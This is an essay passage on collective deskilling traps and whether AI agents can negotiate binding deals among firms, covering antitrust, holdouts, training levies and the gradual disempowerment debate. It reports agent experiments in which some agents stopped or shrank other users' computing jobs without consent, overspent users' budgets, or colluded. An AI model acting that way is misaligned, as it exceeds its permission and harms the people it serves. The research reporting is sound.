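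Binding commitments also make cartels more effective. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* mentions clauses in which a seller promises to match its competitors' prices. These clauses seem to benefit customers, but can make charging the monopoly price every seller's dominant strategy. A regulator could reasonably be suspicious of competitors whose AI agents exchange staffing plans in an encrypted calculation and then fix how much AI the competitors will all use.

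Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. A society of American engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that such bidding would lead to unsafe work, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. The simplest way to stop firms from poaching each other's trainees is for the firms to agree not to hire them, but this is riskier still, because American authorities have brought criminal cases over such agreements.

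A lawsuit over AI itself is testing related questions. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption. Most who answered opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

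Both the lawsuit and the survey concern companies that develop AI, so neither settles how the law would apply to hospitals or accountants that use it. An agreement to preserve skills might be easier to defend, especially if it required firms to train people without limiting the use of AI in the rest of their work. Still, the experts' answers suggest that firms should not assume they would be exempt, and the 100 firms would need legal advice before their agents exchanged any figures.

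Some groups, such as a school class that agrees to write its essays without AI, avoid the problem because their members do not compete in a market. Competing firms might avoid it by making separate contracts with someone outside the industry. A health insurer that expects to need skilled radiologists in ten years could offer to pay each hospital for every junior who passes a test without AI. Each hospital would decide alone whether to accept, so there would be no agreement between hospitals for a court to strike down. But the insurer would have to pay each one enough to make training worthwhile, which for one of the 100 firms means at least 9.7 a year.

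## Why would anyone stay out of a deal that benefits all?

Suppose the lawyers have approved the 100 firms' agreement, the agents negotiate at no cost, and no signer can cheat. Each firm would net 20 a year if all signed, and nothing if none did. Even so, the firms may never all sign, because a contract binds only those that sign it.

### From 100 members to 34

If 99 firms are ready to sign and one refuses, the 99 can abandon the deal and net nothing, or go ahead and net 19.7 each, so they go ahead. The refuser nets 29.7, which is 9.7 more than it would have netted as a member. If a second firm sees this and refuses too, the remaining 98 would still net 19.4 each, so they would also go ahead.

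The same reasoning applies to one firm after another until only 34 members are left, each netting 0.2. The departures stop there because if one more firm left, the rest would cancel the deal. The industry's total gain has fallen from 2,000 a year to 680, though no firm has broken a promise. It is also unclear which firms will be the 34, since each would rather be one of the 66 outsiders.

A pledge that lapses unless all 100 firms sign would solve this if the firms believed it would lapse. But once one firm has refused, the other 99 all want a new contract without it, and the parties to a contract can normally replace it if they all agree. AI agents would make this easier by drafting the replacement in seconds. The firms could make the pledge credible by lodging deposits that they would lose if they ever trained without the hundredth firm. But then a single stubborn or confused firm would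 cost the other 99 a combined 1,950 or so a year.

Requiring every signature also gives firms a reason to become holdouts, who withhold their consent to get better terms. If 99 firms have signed and the pledge really would lapse without the last one, the 99 would together pay up to 1,980 for that signature, so every firm would like to sign last. A deadline helps only if the 99 would let the deal lapse once the deadline passed.

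### Join first, bargain second

The economists Dixit and Olson (1997) argue in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* that earlier writers had not taken the word "voluntary" seriously enough. In their simple model, people first decide independently whether to take part in the bargaining. Those who take part then agree on whatever is best for them as a group. The results range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even very small transaction costs rule out the efficient result.

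A small cost can stop the 100 firms from reaching any deal. Suppose that joining the talks costs a firm 0.25, which it cannot get back. Its decision determines whether there is a deal only if exactly 33 others join, and membership then brings it 0.2, less than the cost of joining. It also does better by staying out in every other case, so staying out is a dominant strategy and the talks never start. If agents cut the cost of joining to 0.15, a deal among 34 firms becomes possible again, but a larger one still loses members.

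One objection to this argument is that it concerns goods nobody can be kept from enjoying. If those who pay could charge everyone else for access, staying out might not be worthwhile. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) answers this objection with an example of two families on an island without electricity. Each family values a good cable at 24 and a basic one at 20. The good cable costs 32 and the basic one 25. If they split the cost of the good cable, each family gains 8. If one family refuses, the other does best to buy the basic cable and sell access to it for 10, half of what access is worth to the refuser. The buyer then gains 5, while the refuser gains 10, which is more than the 8 it would gain by sharing.

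In the later and more general *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen find that two parties reach an efficient deal after all. But when there are more than two parties and participation is voluntary, in some situations every outcome their theory allows is inefficient. Access fees for skills exist in football, where FIFA's rules often make a club that signs a young professional compensate the clubs that trained him. But a firm that expects to hire trained people later, at a negotiated fee, can still leave others to decide how much training to pay for, and they may pay for too little.

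People in laboratories cooperate somewhat more than the theory predicts. When Hong and Lim (2016) tested the game that Dixit and Olson describe, groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than predicted, particularly the larger groups. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* reports another experiment, in which few players joined a coalition whose rules made members do what was best for the coalition as a whole. An AI representative told to get the best result for its principal may behave more like the players in the theory than like the people in the laboratory.

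### Hiding what a shared good is worth

So far we have assumed that every firm knows how much training is worth to the others. In practice, each firm knows only how much it is worth to itself, and has a reason to understate that amount.

If a person values a shared good at 0.8 and her bill depends on the value she reports to the organiser, she can lower her bill by reporting 0.3. Her only risk is that the lower figure stops the project. In a group of ten that could easily happen, but in a group of a thousand one person's figure almost never decides the outcome, so she understates. The organiser can't solve this by promising that the project will go ahead whatever people report, because then everyone can claim it is worth nothing to them. He also can't charge everyone an equal share of the cost, because people who value the good at less than their share would refuse. A faithful AI representative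 would understate on her behalf.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study a yes-or-no decision on which everyone must agree. Each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them, and these values are independent. They prove that, under very mild conditions, the chance that the group says yes when it should falls to zero as the group grows. They give an example where this happens even though everybody knows that yes is the right answer.

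This is a limit on every possible scheme, however clever. The arithmetic is in Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*. If people's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, someone who values the good at *v* adds only

2*v* − 1

to what the organiser can collect when the project goes ahead. The figure is lower than *v* because any price the organiser offers to people with low values is also open to people who pretend to have low values. At 0.8 it is 0.6. At 0.3 it is −0.4, because going ahead when someone reports a low value loses more from the pretenders than it brings in. Across the whole group these figures average zero. A scheme can therefore cover its costs only if it reserves the project for occasions when people happen to value it unusually highly.

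In a large group, such occasions are extremely rare, because high and low values nearly always balance out. The outcome then depends on whether the cost grows with the group. The table gives the best chance any voluntary scheme can offer, calculated with the formula above and a normal approximation. In every row, the good is worth more than it costs at least 99% of the time.

| People in the group | Cost of 0.25 per person | Cost of 2.5 in total |
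|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 21% |
| 30 | 2% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 74% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 93% |

The middle column illustrates Mailath and Postlewaite's result. The last illustrates Hellwig's 2003 finding, which Xi and Xie describe, that a larger group is more likely to succeed if the cost stays the same. Xi and Xie add schemes that work for large groups and need little information about people's values, provided that the cost grows more slowly than roughly the square root of the group's size.

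Keeping people in practice costs more the more people there are, so it belongs in the middle column. But an archive of difficult cases, a simulator program or a standard test costs about the same however many people use it. AI agents could plausibly raise the money for a profession's simulator even if they could never get its members to pay for the hours spent in it.

### Ways round the private-information problem

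*Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations* (Dearden, 1997) sets out the conditions on which the impossibility depends: values are private and independent, everyone contributes voluntarily, the contributions have to cover the cost, and nobody can be excluded. Dropping one of these conditions can allow the project to go ahead, but this has drawbacks.

An outsider could cover the shortfall. In a large group, the outsider would have to pay the cost of the project minus the sum of the lowest values that people might place on it. In the table the lowest value is zero, so the outsider would pay the full cost. A majority could instead force everyone to share the cost, but this may take a lot from people who gain little or nothing.

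Excluding people who don't pay is cheaper. Suppose a college for the 100 people in the table costs 25 and admits only those who pay 0.5. About half of them would pay, which covers the cost. After paying, the members gain about 12.5 in total, half of what the group would have gained if everyone could use the college. The other half is lost because the college turns away people it could have taught at no extra cost. This is much better than almost certain failure, but a fee works only for the part of a skill's value that goes to identifiable users. For example, a college can't charge every patient who might one day need a doctor able to work without AI.

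Some groups cannot use payments. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) study groups that need a certain number of active members, and whose members each know privately how burdensome taking part would be. They recommend that an organiser ask who is willing. If too few say yes, nobody acts. Otherwise, the organiser randomly picks exactly as many volunteers as needed, so each person picked knows that the project would fail if they dropped out.

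Whether this works in a very large group depends on how fast the number of people needed grows with the group's size. The threshold is the group's size to the power of two-thirds, which is 100 for a group of 1,000 and 10,000 for a group of a million. If the number needed grows more slowly than this, success becomes almost certain. If it grows faster, the chance of success falls towards zero, but slowly enough for the scheme to be useful in groups of several thousand. A country that needs 500 engineers who can run the power grid by hand, whatever its population, might find them this way. A profession that needs a third of its members to stay in practice would eventually become too large for the scheme to work. Battaglini and Palfrey conclude that societies of tens of millions need institutions with the power to compel people.

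### Krier's bargaining club and fee

Krier's bargaining club is meant to deal with holdouts by combining homeowners' private figures into one price for a developer. But joining is voluntary, so the club has the problem that Dixit and Olson describe. If 99 homeowners join and agree on a price, the hundredth can stay out and bargain for most of the developer's remaining profit.

Private values are also a problem for the club. Suppose the lowest sums that 100 homeowners would accept are spread evenly between £0 and £20,000, or about £1 million in total. Because the club pays everyone the same, each payment has to be high enough for the homeowner with the highest minimum, so the developer must pay nearly £2 million. A developer who could afford only £1.5 million would give up, even though a deal could have left everyone better off. If the club instead paid each member the sum they entered, £1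 million could be enough, but everyone would have a reason to enter more than their true minimum. Mailath and Postlewaite's proof means that no other payment formula can reliably solve this problem in a large group.

To deter people who keep naming absurdly high prices, Krier proposes a regular fee equal to a percentage of the price they claim. An owner who says a house is worth £10 million pays the fee on £10 million. The 100 firms are instead tempted to understate what training is worth to them, and a fee on their claims would strengthen that temptation. The fee would be more useful if the law required every firm to train unless the others released it, because the others would then be asking for compensation and might exaggerate their losses.

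Krier would also make any coalition that blocks a project compensate the people its veto harms. Like the fee, this works only if it applies to people who never agreed to it. Dixit and Olson likewise end by outlining a form of coercion that restores efficiency.

### The AI layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, reject bargaining as a remedy for a trap that resembles the loss of skills. In their model, firms save money by replacing workers with AI, but the displaced workers then spend less, and the lost sales are spread over every firm in the sector. Each automated task saves a firm *s* and removes ℓ of spending. If there are *N* firms, the firm itself bears only ℓ/*N* of that loss. The parameter *k* sets how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. The share of its tasks that each firm automates is

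acting alone: (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*

all firms acting jointly: (*s* − ℓ)/*k*

*M* firms acting jointly: (*s* − *M*ℓ/*N*)/*k*

The last formula is their Proposition 4. In an example with ten firms, a worker's wage is 1, AI costs 0.3 per task and *k* is 1. Workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost wages. Then *s* is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35. A firm acting alone automates 66.5% of its tasks, while all ten acting jointly would automate 35%, a gap of 31.5 percentage points. If seven firms act jointly, they automate 45.5%, which leaves a third of the gap. The three outsiders still automate 66.5%, so just over half of the gap remains across the sector.

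The model also implies that the seven would not stay together. Compared with no deal, each member gains the equivalent of 2.2% of its original wage bill, but a member that left while the other six carried on would gain 3.7%. By the same calculation, a firm gains by leaving any coalition of more than three. In the case of 100 firms, a coalition can keep 34 members because the loss of one more would end the whole deal. Here, when a member leaves, the others only automate a little more, which is too mild a consequence to hold a large group together.

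Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider workers whose AI agents bargain with their employers. If the agents won severance pay of 0.2 for each automated task, firms would automate less and displaced workers would have more to spend. The gap would narrow from 31.5 points to 22.5, but it would close only if severance replaced all the workers' lost income. The rest of the damage falls on the owners of rival firms, and the rivals' remaining workers, who are still on full pay, have no loss to bargain over. Similarly, a junior employee's agent could press her employer to consider what training is worth to her, but it would not represent the 99 other firms that might one day hire her.

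### Which objections survive binding contracts

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give four reasons why firms can't bargain their way to full cooperation. They assume that agreements aren't binding and that rivals can't check them. If AI agents can supply binding contracts and records that rivals can check, each reason should be reconsidered.

The first reason is that a member gains by breaking the agreement, whatever the others do. A large enough deposit removes this gain for firms that have signed, but it doesn't remove the gain from never signing.

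They also argue that one firm's harm to any other is too small to justify a negotiation, even though the total harm is large. Agents would help a lot here, since they could handle thousands of small claims at once. But easier negotiation does not stop a firm from staying out and still benefiting from what the others do, or from hiding what the deal is worth to it.

The third reason is that rivals cannot observe how much a firm automates, so they cannot write a contract about it. This reason disappears if compliance can be verified, which for skills is possible only to the extent that tests and records show who can still do the work unaided.

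Finally, automation has large costs that a firm cannot recover, so rivals cannot undo a breach by punishing it later. A deposit paid in advance addresses this problem, but not delay before the agreement is signed. A firm that expects long negotiations may close its training programme in the meantime, and its mentors may have left by the time the others are ready to sign.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that incentives, not transaction costs, are the obstacle. This is still correct for the 100 firms when contracts bind, but the incentive that matters is then to stay out of the deal rather than to cheat on it.

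In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, more competition widens the gap, and a monopolist has none. The same is true of skills, since an industry's only employer would receive the whole benefit of its training. Some of their other results apply less well to skills. In the model, lost demand returns when displaced workers find equally good jobs, and firms automate too little if the new jobs pay better than the old ones. But a worker's new job does not restore the skill that the old one maintained. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also say that the loss of demand may so far be too small to detect. Their model is therefore useful for its account of coalitions, but it is not evidence about deskilling.

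### Training levies

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that automating it causes other firms. In the ten-firm example the tax is 0.315 per task, and each firm acting alone then automates the efficient 35%. A tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records that rivals could never see. But if only one country taxes automation, firms may move the work abroad.

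A tax on automation would be a poor way to protect skills, because a firm can automate heavily and still train its juniors. A training levy is more direct. Suppose each of the 100 firms has to pay into a fund that is shared equally among the firms that train.

| Levy on each firm | Firms that train | Total gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 400 |
| 5 | 51 | 1,020 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,000 |

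With a levy of 5, the fund holds 500, which is shared among the firms that train. Training costs a firm 9.7 more than it returns, so firms join only while each share covers that loss, and 51 firms train. With a levy of 10, every firm trains and gets its whole levy back. Nobody has to persuade the last firm to sign, and no firm has to reveal what training is worth to it.

Whoever sets a levy has to know whether the programmes are worth funding. If AI improved until a programme was worth only 0.05 to each firm, a levy of 10 would still keep all 100 programmes open, and each firm would lose 5 a year. Under a voluntary contract, the firms would let the programmes close. Britain's construction levy, which dates from the 1960s, has a partial safeguard against this. The training board has to show that it has the support of most of the employers who would pay, and that those supporters would pay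 more than half of the money.

A levy can also fund something other than what its designers wanted. Since 2017, large British employers have paid an apprenticeship levy of 0.5% of their pay bill above £3 million, and in England they can spend it on approved training. The number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell from about 495,000 in the year before the levy to about 376,000 in the year after. Employers also moved towards older staff and higher-level courses. The government changed the training standards and funding rules at about the same time, so the levy may not have caused the fall, but a levy clearly doesn't guarantee that more beginners will learn a trade. A levy meant to preserve human skill would have to pay for juniors who can pass a test without AI, rather than for courses.

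### Required practice

A regulator can also require the practice itself. American pilots who want to carry passengers must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, handling the controls themselves. American doctors who interpret mammograms must read at least 960 every two years. Such rules apply to every licence holder, so nobody can stay out and still benefit from other people's practice. They also remove the cost advantage a hospital or airline would gain by letting skills lapse.

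These rules preserve only what they count. The flying rule counts landings, and Margondai and colleagues report that pilots' manual skills have survived automation better than their ability to diagnose failures. That is consistent with the rule's focus on landings, although manual skills may simply be more durable. The mammography rule counts images read, so it would not by itself distinguish a radiologist who studies each image from one who approves whatever an AI has marked. A rule designed for work with AI would need to require unaided work and test the judgement that people are most likely to lose.

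Compulsion and bargaining can also work together. Studies of voluntary deals usually assume that if somebody refuses, nothing happens. In *Public goods, participation constraints, and democracy*, Grüner and Koriyama (2012) assume instead that a refusal leads to a majority vote, with everyone paying an equal share of the cost. There may then be efficient deals that everyone prefers to the vote. For example, if one of the 100 identical firms refused and a vote then made all of them train, that firm would net 20, the same as if it had signed, instead of 29.7.

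The fallback also affects the terms of the deal. If most firms value training highly and would win the vote, they have little reason to compensate the firms that value it less, which lose 5 a year if they must train without payment. A fair scheme might exempt those firms or charge them less.

The Netherlands already has a version of this arrangement. Unions and employers' associations negotiate an agreement for their sector, which may include contributions to a training fund. The government can then extend the agreement to firms that did not sign it. AI agents could help many more firms negotiate the contribution and the tests, and the extension would prevent firms from gaining by staying out.

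## Does a capable agent for everyone make agreement easier?

Training levies and compulsory agreements need a government that acts for its citizens. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give reasons to doubt that governments will keep doing so. They argue that economies and states have served people fairly well partly because neither could run without human work and consent. As AI takes over the work, competition could gradually shift influence away from people, even if every AI does what its owner wants.

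The paper started a dispute about AI representatives. Both sides want people to have them but disagree about whether that would be enough.

### Advisers who see it coming

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that faithful and wise AI would largely prevent the outcome the paper describes. He expects people to ask their AI where a proposed arrangement will lead. If shareholders learn that a new company structure would leave them powerless within ten years, they will vote against it. Voters and ministers have similar reasons to protect their own positions, so nobody needs to be public-spirited. If a few organisations escape human control anyway, everyone else's AI advisers will detect it, and people can take those organisations to court.

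This conclusion has limits. Greenblatt expects *some* people to keep control, and thinks power could well end up with a small group. He also makes an exception for problems that people can solve only by coordinating.

A collective deskilling trap falls within that exception. Shareholders who foresee a bad company structure can vote it down, but a firm that foresees the loss of its industry's skills can't prevent it alone. The agents of the 100 firms could therefore all predict the outcome perfectly without changing it.

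Critics also questioned the earlier steps of the argument. One argued that chief executives and prime ministers have less freedom than Greenblatt assumes, because they keep their jobs by doing what their institutions need. Another pointed to climate change, where governments have had detailed warnings for decades and have still done too little. A third imagined an AI that confirms its user is losing power but declines to help reform the government because its overseers would not allow it.

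### Krueger's two teams

David Krueger, a co-author of the paper, illustrates his case with two competing teams of people and AI. Whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives. The people in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in team B give the same instruction but also tell their AI to make sure they stay in charge. Krueger predicts that team A will survive, but its people will no longer be in power. He also argues that once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits days for its human members to decide will fall behind.

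Greenblatt asked why only one team should survive. If both can, team B may end up with a somewhat smaller share. He also thinks that team B's condition is a small disadvantage once AI is reliably aligned, because its AI can seek power in the same way as team A's, as long as it leaves people the final say over what to do with the resources.

He then considered two AI companies that have not yet solved alignment, competing in a race that only one can win. Company B's lead is random, anywhere from −3 to +3 months. If B pauses for a month to work on alignment, it still wins a third of the time. If that work has a 50% chance of success, B wins with its people in charge one time in six, compared with about one in two if it had no need to pause. This is a large loss, but it happens only once.

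Krueger expects people to face such setbacks repeatedly, because they have to keep checking their AI. A team that falls 1% behind its rival once and then keeps pace still has 99% of the rival's power years later. If it falls another 1% behind every week, the losses compound, and it has 59% of the rival's power after one year and 7% after five.

Holding the final vote on a decision may take few resources, but understanding the decision takes ongoing practice, and a firm that trains alone loses 9.7 every year it continues. Greenblatt could therefore be right that people can stay in charge with few resources, while Krueger is right that competition erodes their ability to judge the decisions they control.

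### The race to commit first

David Duvenaud, another co-author and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks the dispute depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, and says he isn't certain which. He gives the example of small states in an arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might instead compete to commit themselves first, or weaker parties might reject a complicated power-sharing deal for fear that it would eventually ruin them.

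The economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1960 how a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to make concessions. Suppose two hospitals can share a training scheme that costs 10 and is worth 12 to each of them, and a second scheme would add nothing. If they bargain, they split the cost and net 7 each. But if hospital A first binds itself never to pay, hospital B does best to pay the whole cost, since it then nets 2 instead of nothing.

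| Net for hospital A, hospital B | B commits never to pay | B stays open to a deal |
|---|---|---|
| A commits never to pay | 0, 0 | 12, 2 |
| A stays open to a deal | 2, 12 | 7, 7 |

Suppose both hospitals must decide whether to commit without seeing the other's choice. In the only equilibrium where they behave alike, each commits with probability 5/7. About half the time, both commit and there is no scheme. Each hospital nets 3.4 on average, less than half of what it would get if neither could commit.

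The 100 firms could similarly race to stay out of a training pledge. A pledge needs only 34 members to be worthwhile, so the first 66 firms to bind themselves to stay out could leave the training to the other 34. If a 67th firm also bound itself, too few would remain for a pledge to work.

AI agents could make these races more common because they can bind their principals within seconds. They could also make commitments visible sooner, and a hospital that sees in time that the other will never pay can still save the scheme. Some commitments are harmless, such as a promise to pay half if the other hospital does too. A contract system could accept such promises but decline to enforce a flat refusal to bargain.

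Duvenaud also fears that a weaker party will reject a deal it cannot fully understand. In the contract with side payments, a firm that places a low value on training nets 5 a year. Suppose its agent suspects that a stronger agent has hidden something in the wording that would turn this gain into a loss of 40. The firm should refuse if it thinks the chance of this is above one in nine, so suspicion alone could cause an honest contract to fail.

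### Firms and states get agents too

In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) argues that the main difficulty is that companies and states will have AI representatives too. As an illustration, he supposes that individuals now have 60% of the world's capacity to pursue goals, while companies and states have 20% each. Individuals' share would rise if only they got representatives, but companies and states can pay for more computing power.

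Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers than their own. Kulveit thinks AI will make the contest more unequal. At present both sides rely on human thinking, so a clever outsider can sometimes outwit the cleverest person in the company. That becomes much less likely when the outsider has a cheap model and the company runs the best one available for as long as it likes.

Companies also find it easier to coordinate their agents. A thousand agents working for one company can share its plans and pursue the same goal, while the agents of a thousand residents serve people who want different things. Kulveit concludes that people also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens. He still wants people to have representatives, which he expects to help a little.

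Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, is more hopeful about ordinary customers. *The economics of agents* (Cowen, 2026) quotes his argument that companies already outthink their customers, for example by selling overpriced insurance at the end of a booking. Personal agents could narrow this gap by doing the research that customers have no time for. This seems right where there is a best answer, such as the cheapest adequate insurance, because once an agent has found it, a better agent can't improve on it. In a negotiation over how to divide a gain, however, a good agent doesn't help much if the other side has a better one.

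Cowen adds that suppliers may use agents to collude, perhaps without the merchants intending it, though he expects such arrangements to be unstable.

Duvenaud gives a reason to worry about Kulveit's remedy. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025, he argued that liberal democracy spread because states needed educated and productive citizens to compete with other states. If AI can produce and fight in people's place, states lose much of their reason to treat people well or keep them skilled. People would then do best to secure a state that serves them while it still depends on their work.

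### When a strong agent meets a weak one

How much a stronger agent gains depends partly on whether it can negotiate better terms. The clearest test with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee received a $100 budget. Their agents then negotiated without consulting them. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000.

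The researchers ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
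| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness rating, from 1 to 7 (4 is even) | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger agent was worth 12–13% of the price to its user. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent.

Participants didn't notice the disadvantage. Afterwards, 28 people who had been represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other ranked their results from all the markets, without knowing which model had represented them in each. Seventeen preferred their result from Opus and 11 preferred their result from Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. The stakes were low, and the participants were volunteers who worked for an AI company. People might look harder at a deal about their salary, but they could rarely compare it with the deal a better agent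 would have made.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested larger purchases, though without real money. Nine models haggled over electronics, vehicles and houses. The retail prices were real, and only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost. Sellers with weak agents earned about 9.5% less against strong buying agents, while buyers with weak agents paid about 2% more against strong selling agents. Buying agents sometimes went over their users' budgets or paid more than the retail price. Those with generous budgets also tended to settle too early, although their instructions were to get the lowest price they could.

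Today's agents might have a larger advantage. Agents in several other experiments were poor strategists, which limits what a strong agent can take from a weak one. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted. The agents used this information accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the result. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), agents largely ignored their bargaining power. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and agents made larger concessions when they were strong than when they were weak. As agents improve, they may get better at exploiting an advantage and at finding deals that suit both sides.

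Even when agents reach agreement, they can waste much of its value. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares language models in supply-chain negotiations with ideally rational bargainers. The models closed 98.9% of deals but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the ideal bargainers. After accounting for losses from delay, the models kept 66% of the possible gain, compared with 96% for the ideal bargainers. Flagship models acting as buyers took advantage of impatient sellers, while weaker models failed to claim part of the gain.

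These results are mostly about how agents divide a gain, and less about whether a group can escape a deskilling trap. In the firms' contract with side payments, the agents settled on an annual payment of 10 from each high-value firm to a low-value one. If the high-value firms had better agents, they might push the payment down to 5.5. Each low-value firm would then net 0.5 instead of 5, and each high-value firm 39.5 instead of 35, but all 100 would still train. Unequal agents can therefore make an escape unfair without preventing it, though the deal is at risk when the weaker side suspects that it is being outplayed.

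The weaker side may be a worker rather than a firm. A junior employee who wants more practice has little to offer an employer that no longer needs her work, and a better negotiator can't change that. Inequality may also build up over many deals. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, warn that markets run by agents could worsen inequality, and consider auctions as a way to share resources more fairly.

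### More agents, less coordination

Two agents haggling over a bicycle is a much simpler negotiation than one among the 100 agents that the firms would need. Anthropic reports in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, but have trouble when the others are peers with their own goals.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with more recent models. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers, each with their own agent, shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Agents running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could message each other freely and 7% when they couldn't, compared with 64% for a single agent that served everyone.

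Larger groups did worse partly because many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. With GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. Agents based on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so it could help the group while hurting the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk.

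These agents could communicate with little effort, but they still coordinated badly. In a simulated clinic where each patient had an agent, agents that could read shared patient notes but not message one another mostly did at least as well as agents that could do both. This is evidence that easy communication isn't enough for agreement. But Paliskara and colleagues found that simple rules helped a great deal. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what other callers said raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. In the task with a shared computing budget, adding a lead agent improved results at every group size.

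The agents in these experiments couldn't write binding contracts, which have helped AI agents cooperate in other experiments. But before the 100 firms can sign a contract, someone has to propose terms, decide which claims come first and notice who hasn't replied. The firms would probably need to agree on a procedure for this before their agents start negotiating. Paliskara and colleagues found that preventing agents from placing a group order until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task did. It would be easy to apply the same rule to signing a contract.

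### Would people ask for protection?

An AI representative can protect a skill only if the person it represents wants it to. The most direct evidence on whether people want this comes from the experiment with chess students, who requested more and more tips although they knew that this hurt their learning. An agent that inferred their wishes from their choices would have concluded that they wanted more help, but it might have concluded the opposite if it had asked them at the start of the course.

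One common cause of such reversals is what economists call present bias. Suppose an hour of practice takes effort worth 10 and brings a benefit of 12 later, and a student counts anything in the future at 70% of its value. On Sunday, Monday's practice looks worthwhile to her, because the effort counts as 7 and the benefit as 8.4. On Monday, the effort counts as the full 10 and the benefit still as 8.4, so she would rather have the answer.

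The agent can obey Monday's instruction and give her the answer, or obey Sunday's and refuse, and it isn't obvious which is more faithful. Delaying any change to her practice rules by a day can avoid this conflict, because a change made on Monday can then affect only Tuesday's practice. On Monday, Tuesday's practice still looks worthwhile, so she has no reason to change the rule. She could still avoid the rule by using a different AI service.

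Agents may also misunderstand what their users want. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices gave away books through agents that had talked to them for about five minutes. For any two books, the agent's ranking matched its user's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about people, not because they traded badly. People find it harder to say which of their skills they will be glad to have in ten years than which books they like.

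Clear instructions may not be enough either. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the prices it got, and Project Swap also found that the model mattered more than the instructions. But the agents did follow instructions about their own behaviour. One employee asked his agent to act like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, and it did so throughout the negotiations. An instruction such as "don't give me the answer until I have tried" also concerns the agent's own behaviour, so the agent can follow it without having to outbargain anybody.

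Companies may not offer such agents. Collison suspects that agents on the consumer's side will win in the market, but he says it isn't clear what being on the consumer's side means. A company that earns money from use has a reason to give the student her answer on Monday, and so does any company that fears losing her to a less strict competitor.

Some people have good reasons not to practise. A radiologist two years from retirement may want the quickest accurate reading, and a student may need to pass a course in a subject she will never use again. Even with perfect self-control, people would still give too little weight to the benefits their skills bring to others. Someone who would keep practising if her colleagues did the same needs an agent that asks whether she would practise alone and whether she would practise if the whole group did.

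### Losing practice at bargaining

Negotiation is itself a skill, and people would lose practice at it if agents did all of it. In Project Deal, each employee gave an interview of less than ten minutes and then had nothing more to do until the agents had finished. Anthropic doesn't think people should use agents this way outside an experiment. But as agents become more reliable, people will have less reason to step in.

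There is little direct evidence on whether people who delegate their bargaining get worse at it, but there is better evidence that people defer to agents on matters of judgement. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. The researchers chose at random which option the agent would favour, so the merits of the options can't explain why the analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time. The analysts may have deferred because the decision seemed close, and they might have resisted a clearly bad recommendation. Still, a manager who formally approves a contract may in practice be leaving the decision to the agent that drafted it.

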